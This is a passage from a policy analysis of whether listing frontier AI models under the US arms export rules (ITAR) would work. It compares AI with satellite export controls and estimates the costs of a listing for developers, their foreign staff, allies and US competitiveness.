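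Chao was slightly more favourable to the controls. He said they might have slowed other countries' space programmes or made them more expensive, but had not stopped them. Young argued that they had sped up foreign programmes, and gave India as an example, though neither Young nor Chao measured the effect.

The monitoring rules were also poorly suited to the problem that had led Congress to act. According to the Departments of Defense and State, American manufacturers had to provide security in Russia for a table built to hold a satellite, even after the satellite had been moved to the rocket. The law did not require monitoring when American and Russian engineers discussed how to modify a Russian engine for a new American rocket, although those talks were closer to the kind of help that had worried Congress in 1996.

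The case for controlling the most advanced equipment was much stronger. The departments wanted to keep military satellites and the best imaging systems on the list. The CSIS group agreed that critical technologies belonged there, but objected to controlling everything in the category just because some of it was sensitive.

### Where AI resembles satellites and where it differs

Like communications satellites, general-purpose AI models have a large civilian market and some military uses. Foreign companies also build American models into their own products. If a model were on the Munitions List, a German software company that used it could need State Department approval to sell its product in another country. The company would then have the same reason to choose an ITAR-free alternative as a European satellite maker had.

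In the 1996 case, the Chinese gained from engineers' advice, which ITAR covered whether or not the satellite was on the list. Similarly, an American engineer who helps a foreign military adapt a chatbot to aim missiles probably already needs approval. Putting the chatbot itself on the list would add controls on many other customers without making that help any more illegal.

A listing ordered by Congress would be legally safer than one the State Department made alone, but it could be slow to reverse. After Congress ordered the listing of satellites, Congress took more than 14 years to let the President reverse it. In that time many of the controlled parts had become ordinary products abroad, and AI models become ordinary much faster than those parts did.

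Other differences weaken the comparison. A satellite maker sells a few expensive products to known buyers and can apply for a licence for each sale, whereas an AI company may have millions of users. A satellite designer must choose parts years before launch, but a software company can sometimes replace one AI model with another in days. Foreign customers could therefore abandon a listed model much faster than they abandoned American satellite parts, though they could also return faster if the controls ended.

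AI also differs from satellites in what other countries can supply. By 2012 several countries could supply satellites like those the departments wanted to take off the list, but in July 2026 the strongest Chinese open-weight model could not match the best American models at attacking well-defended software. Rivals might catch up, but until they do, a control on that ability could deny them more than the satellite listing did.

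Foreign AI developers also find it harder to avoid American technology than foreign satellite makers did. A European company could build a satellite with no American parts, but many foreign AI models depend on American chips, whose export the Commerce Department controls. A developer could therefore offer a model free of ITAR and still need US government permission to expand the data centre that runs it.

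The greatest difference between AI weights and communications satellites is that weights can be copied. A foreign buyer who misuses a satellite has only one, and building another takes years. The security case for controlling weights is therefore stronger than it was for satellites, though the same is not true of API access.

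## What a listing would cost AI developers, allies and the United States

A satellite maker under ITAR had to keep track of its parts and its customers. An AI developer would have to keep track of its own staff as well, because many of the people who build American models are foreign. An invented company shows how this would work. It trains a frontier model in San Francisco and runs it in data centres in Texas, Britain, Ireland and Japan. Assume that it has:

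- 1,000 technical staff, of whom 200 are foreign persons
- 60 people among those 200 who hold or once held citizenship of China or another country under ITAR's policy of denial
- 5,000 companies and 10 million individuals abroad among its customers
- $20 billion in yearly revenue, with $8 billion of it from abroad

The customer and revenue figures are round-number assumptions that only indicate scale. The staff figures are also assumptions, but published data partly support them.

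### How many AI staff are foreign persons

AI companies do not publish this number. The best-known figure on foreign talent is much higher than the 20 per cent assumed here. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a Georgetown University research centre's finding that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. But many of them are not foreign persons under ITAR, because they have become citizens or permanent residents.

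The share of foreign persons at a frontier developer can be roughly estimated from national data. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts the foreign-born share of doctorate-level computer and mathematical scientists at 58 per cent in 2021. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Figure 2. Nativity of U.S. civilian labor force in IT occupations*, 15.0 per cent of software developers in 2010–14 were naturalised citizens and 22.2 per cent were noncitizens, so about 60 per cent of the foreign-born developers lacked citizenship. If the same was true of the scientists, about 35 per cent of them were noncitizens. If two-fifths of those noncitizens had green cards, which is a guess, about 21 per cent of the scientists were foreign persons. The citizenship data are old, so the true share at a frontier developer could easily be 10 or 30 per cent.

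Visa records give lower numbers because they omit some foreign workers. The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that holders of the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers, make up 4.3 per cent of the American AI workforce. This estimate excludes foreign graduates working on student visas and covers many jobs far from the frontier. Frontier developers have been seeking more H-1B workers. Business Today (2026) reports that certified H-1B applications rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

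The assumption that 60 people come from countries under the denial policy is rougher. Just Security cites a count in which 38 per cent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China, but that count includes researchers who work in China.

Immigration policy would also affect the cost of a listing. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other companies from a programme that many employers use to sponsor green cards. If green cards become harder to get, more engineers will remain foreign persons for longer.

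### If the State Department listed only the weights

The company would have to stop its 200 foreign employees from accessing the weights until it had licences for those employees. The same would apply to unpublished details of how to train or modify the model, which would become technical data. At an AI laboratory, such details appear in shared code, meeting notes and everyday messages, so the company would have to restrict access to most of its internal systems by nationality.

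The company could apply for licences for the 140 people whom the denial policy does not cover. If each waited DDTC's recent average of 43 days, together they would lose about 6,000 days of controlled work, or more than 16 years of one person's time. The fee would hardly matter, since the company's next registration would cost $152,500 if DDTC approved all 140 applications. The State Department could avoid most of the delay by giving several months' notice, as it did with its 2025 revision, but each new foreign recruit would still need a licence before starting controlled work.

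DDTC would probably refuse licences for the other 60. These people could work on older models or published research, and use the finished product as ordinary customers do. Some might lose access to parts of the model they had designed.

The data centre in Britain might qualify for the AUKUS exemption if its operator became an Authorized User and the State Department did not put AI models on the Excluded Technology List. The centres in Ireland and Japan would need licences if foreign staff there could access the decrypted weights. The company could instead serve European customers from Texas, but some would object. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to prefer models that run in domestic data centres, so that they depend less on decisions made elsewhere.

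Foreign customers could keep their subscriptions, but the company might need DDTC to approve an agreement before its engineers helped an insurer in Lyon adapt the model to process claims.

### If the listing also covered access

Controlling access would affect far more people. Foreign employees in design or accounts who only used the finished model would need permission, and so would the foreign staff of American customers. After the June 2026 order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it might collect data on citizenship, according to HSF Kramer.

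| | Weights listed | Weights listed and access controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign staff who train or modify the model | Licences for 140, probable refusal for 60 | The same |
| Foreign staff who only use the finished model | No licence | Licence or exemption |
| Data centres in Ireland and Japan | Licence if foreign staff can reach decrypted weights | The same |
| 5,000 foreign companies | Approval for engineers' help | Approval for each company, or an exemption |
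| 10 million foreign individuals | No licence for ordinary use | An exemption, or loss of service |
| American customers | No change, unless they hold the weights | Must keep foreign employees out or get approval |

DDTC could not handle this through ordinary licensing. It ruled on about 25,000 applications in fiscal year 2026, so one agreement for each of the company's 5,000 foreign business customers would add a fifth to its caseload. Five such developers would double it, not counting applications on behalf of individuals. Makers of aircraft parts and radar would presumably wait longer too, because they apply to the same office.

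The State Department would therefore have to exempt most ordinary use. The cost to the company would depend more on how broad the exemption was than on the listing. A broad exemption might leave $7 billion of the company's $8 billion in foreign revenue unaffected, while a narrow one could put nearly all $8 billion at risk.

### What a technology control plan can do

Companies in other industries already manage foreign employees' access through a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who may see controlled information and under what conditions. According to Just Security, BIS looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation in such a plan. Under its plan, an aircraft maker might keep one design folder on a separate server and record who opens it.

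An AI developer would need different records. Its internal models may be more capable and less restricted than the public versions, so an employee could get controlled information from a model without opening a controlled file. Just Security therefore recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

The article also recommends that companies vet employees more strictly the more access they have. A company would check most employees' immigration status and compare their names with government watch lists. Employees who use unreleased models, or test whether those models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who could copy the weights or switch off the safeguards would face the strictest checks. For them, the company could borrow from the government's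 rules for security clearances, which cover foreign influence and financial trouble, and could repeat the checks throughout their employment.

Vetting of this kind is a better way to find risky employees than looking at passports. A Canadian with large secret debts may be a greater danger than a Chinese citizen who left China as a child and has no ties there. A company can and should vet its American staff in the same way, since foreign spies recruit Americans too.

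California law makes part of this vetting harder. If an employer hires an outside firm to prepare an investigative report on someone, it generally has to disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy. A specialist in economic espionage told the Senate that such rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because the report could warn a spy. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed defence and intelligence agencies to offer AI companies help, including with vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could withhold the sensitive findings from the company and tell it only whether the government recommends giving the person access.

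A control plan does not replace a licence. It works well under the present rules because most of the model is not controlled, so the company only has to restrict a few activities. According to Just Security, Chinese nationals could probably keep using internal models as long as they stayed out of tests designed to produce weapons information. If the weights were a defense article, the company would have to restrict access to the model itself. Even with good vetting, it would still need 140 licences, and the policy of denial would still apply.

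The State Department could solve this by creating an exemption for vetted employees of American companies, like the one ITAR already gives foreign companies. Without it, a licensed customer in London might find it easier to employ a Chinese engineer to work on the model than the developer in San Francisco would.

Just Security's main evidence for control plans is that companies have used them for decades. This makes them a proven way to comply with export law, but Just Security does not estimate how many leaks they have prevented, so it is less certain that they would stop a determined spy.

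### What the June cut-off cost

HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its order. Woodward and Rogoyski report that customers who used the models through the big cloud companies lost access at the same moment, and that some businesses stopped in the middle of a task. Legion, the American company that sued, said losing access had significantly affected its business because it has teams in Canada.

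Anthropic's revenue does not show a large lasting loss. It was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rahman, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The third-quarter figure was 45 per cent higher than the second quarter's, so revenue must have been about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first. Quarterly growth therefore fell from nearly 150 per cent to 45 per cent. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to stronger competition, customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's models, the company's data retention rules, and perhaps the season. Some customers may also have left because of the cut-off, but the totals cannot show how many.

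These figures are a poor guide to what a listing would cost, because the order was short-lived and covered only two models. A longer interruption would give customers more reason to switch, and a large customer can switch within months. The Defense Department, which blacklisted Anthropic in March, announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, Fortune (2026) reports. In its October filing to go public, Anthropic warned investors that future rules on dealings with China could restrict whom it serves and reduce its market, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). Companies have a legal incentive to disclose every risk they can think of, so the warning shows only that Anthropic considers such rules possible.

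### How allies reacted

Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation. The order ended the offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. The concern also reached small businesses in New Zealand, where HGM Legal's *Global AI shut down* explained American deemed-export rules to local firms.

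Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, conclude from the episode that a government relying on an American model for cyber defence can lose access within days, whatever its alliances, and that the law bars the supplier from restoring it. They add that China could similarly cut off countries that depend on its companies' future models.

The episode led to bargaining over access. The G7 countries discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", and in July Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give Mythos to more organisations, including some abroad. In September, Chicago Policy Review predicted that close allies would negotiate for better models, shorter delays and guarantees against sudden withdrawal. It proposed a formal agreement in which the United States would state when it might restrict access, and allies would accept common security standards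 and limits on sharing the technology further. Such an agreement could work under either ITAR or the EAR, but under ITAR it would probably need an exemption like the one for AUKUS, which took effect nine months after Congress authorised it.

### How far allies could do without American models

The other response is "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run and control without another government's permission. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can achieve only part of this. The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, compared with about 5 megawatts for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer.

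The big national programmes still depend on American technology. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it uses American chips and had to accept limits on working with China. The European Union hopes to mobilise €200 billion, partly for large computing centres that will run on imported chips. Most of this spending began before June 2026, so it was not a reaction to the order. In April, for example, Britain launched a £500 million programme for its own AI companies.

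A government could gain a cheaper kind of independence by running open-weight models on its own computers for its most sensitive work. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost of adapting a model to a national language at less than $10 million. The model would be weaker than the leading American ones, but nobody could switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping the weights in the country, because a download site can close. In July, reports that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models led a group representing 179 founders and companies to ask it not to.

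Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, which helped persuade even its European allies to build their own system, Galileo. Russia and China built or revived theirs, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. The comparison helps explain why countries would want their own frontier models, but it is less useful on timing, because a ten-year-old navigation system still works, while a country that spends ten years building a frontier model will finish far behind.

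A munitions listing would probably give allies more reason to look for alternatives than the June order did, because a listing would be harder to reverse. But it could reassure them if it came with a published exemption, which the June order lacked.

### Slower joint work on defence and safety

The June order cut off allied cyber defenders, among other foreigners. Chatham House argues that restricting allies and foreign AI safety institutes leaves the United States less prepared for a shared crisis, because fewer people can study the models and warn each other. This is a forecast, and no one has counted how many attacks, if any, succeeded because a defender lacked Mythos for 18 days.

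The risk is easier to see in biology. Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed models whose biological expertise often exceeded that of human experts, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. American and foreign specialists need to test such models together, and those tests can already require ITAR licences. If the models themselves were defense articles, a Japanese or German tester might need permission even to examine their weights for ordinary faults.

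Joint weapons projects would face a smaller change, because their engineers already work under ITAR agreements. Their difficulty would be delay, since an allied manufacturer that built a listed model into a drone's software would need authorization for each new version of the model, unless its agreement covered future versions.

### Would researchers or companies leave?

Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89 per cent between 2017 and 2025, including an 80 per cent drop in 2025 alone. Export controls on models cannot explain the fall, because Commerce had never enforced any. But the fall means that a listing would come when American developers are already finding it harder to recruit abroad.

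Anthropic told investors that talent is one of its most important advantages and that immigration limits could make hiring harder, according to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). ITIF, a think tank, predicts in *Don’t Push Global Talent to America’s Competitors* (2026), its statement on the green-card suspensions, that workers who cannot stay will take jobs and innovation to countries such as Canada and Britain. The prediction is plausible, but the statement includes no measurements to support it. An editor's note in *Closing America’s Front Door* (O'Brien, 2026) points to research linking limits on skilled immigration to less innovation. But that research concerns visas, and someone who needs an export licence can still live and work in the country.

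China is the alternative that matters most for security. It recruits researchers through state programmes and has announced a new visa for foreign science graduates. An engineer whom ITAR shut out of an American laboratory might take a job in Beijing. ITAR would forbid the engineer to share technical data there, but American officials would find that very hard to enforce, so a rule meant to keep know-how from China could send some of it there.

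Whole companies would find it harder to leave than individuals would. The invented company could not move its existing weights to Toronto without a licence, and its American engineers would remain subject to ITAR there. It would also need chips that the Commerce Department controls. It could more easily put some of its work abroad, as a few space companies did, in a new laboratory staffed by foreign researchers who had never seen its controlled work.

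### What strict control might gain

A listing could make weights safer by reducing the number of people able to copy them. The gain would depend on how many foreign persons already have access. If 50 of a company's 1,000 staff can reach the weights and ten of those 50 are foreign persons, a listing would remove at most ten people, some of whom could regain access once DDTC approved their licences. The company could remove 30 people by cutting access from 50 to 20, whatever their nationality. There are no public figures on how many thefts of weights either measure would prevent.

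A listing might also lengthen the American lead. Woodward and Rogoyski, who are generally critical of the June order, concede that a control that eventually fails can still harm a country by shutting it out for months or years. They are writing about allies, but the same reasoning applies to rivals. Chicago Policy Review argues for selling most models widely and keeping only the best on American-controlled servers, where the developer can monitor or withdraw access. That would preserve part of the longer lead without making the models munitions.

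A listing would lengthen the American lead only if it delayed Chinese developers more than American ones. If every American developer resembled the invented company and progress depended only on staff time, excluding 60 people for a year and delaying 140 others by 43 days would lose about 76 of 1,000 person-years, or a little under one month of progress in the first year. The listing would then have to delay Chinese developers by more than that in the same year to lengthen the lead.

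A delay of that size is quite possible if Chinese developers rely heavily on American models, but much less likely if they mostly use their own research. The calculation probably understates the American loss, because a few exceptional researchers may matter more than dozens of others. However, it may overstate the loss if the excluded staff do useful work on something else. It also leaves out the lost sales that would have paid for the next model and allies' reduced access to the current one.
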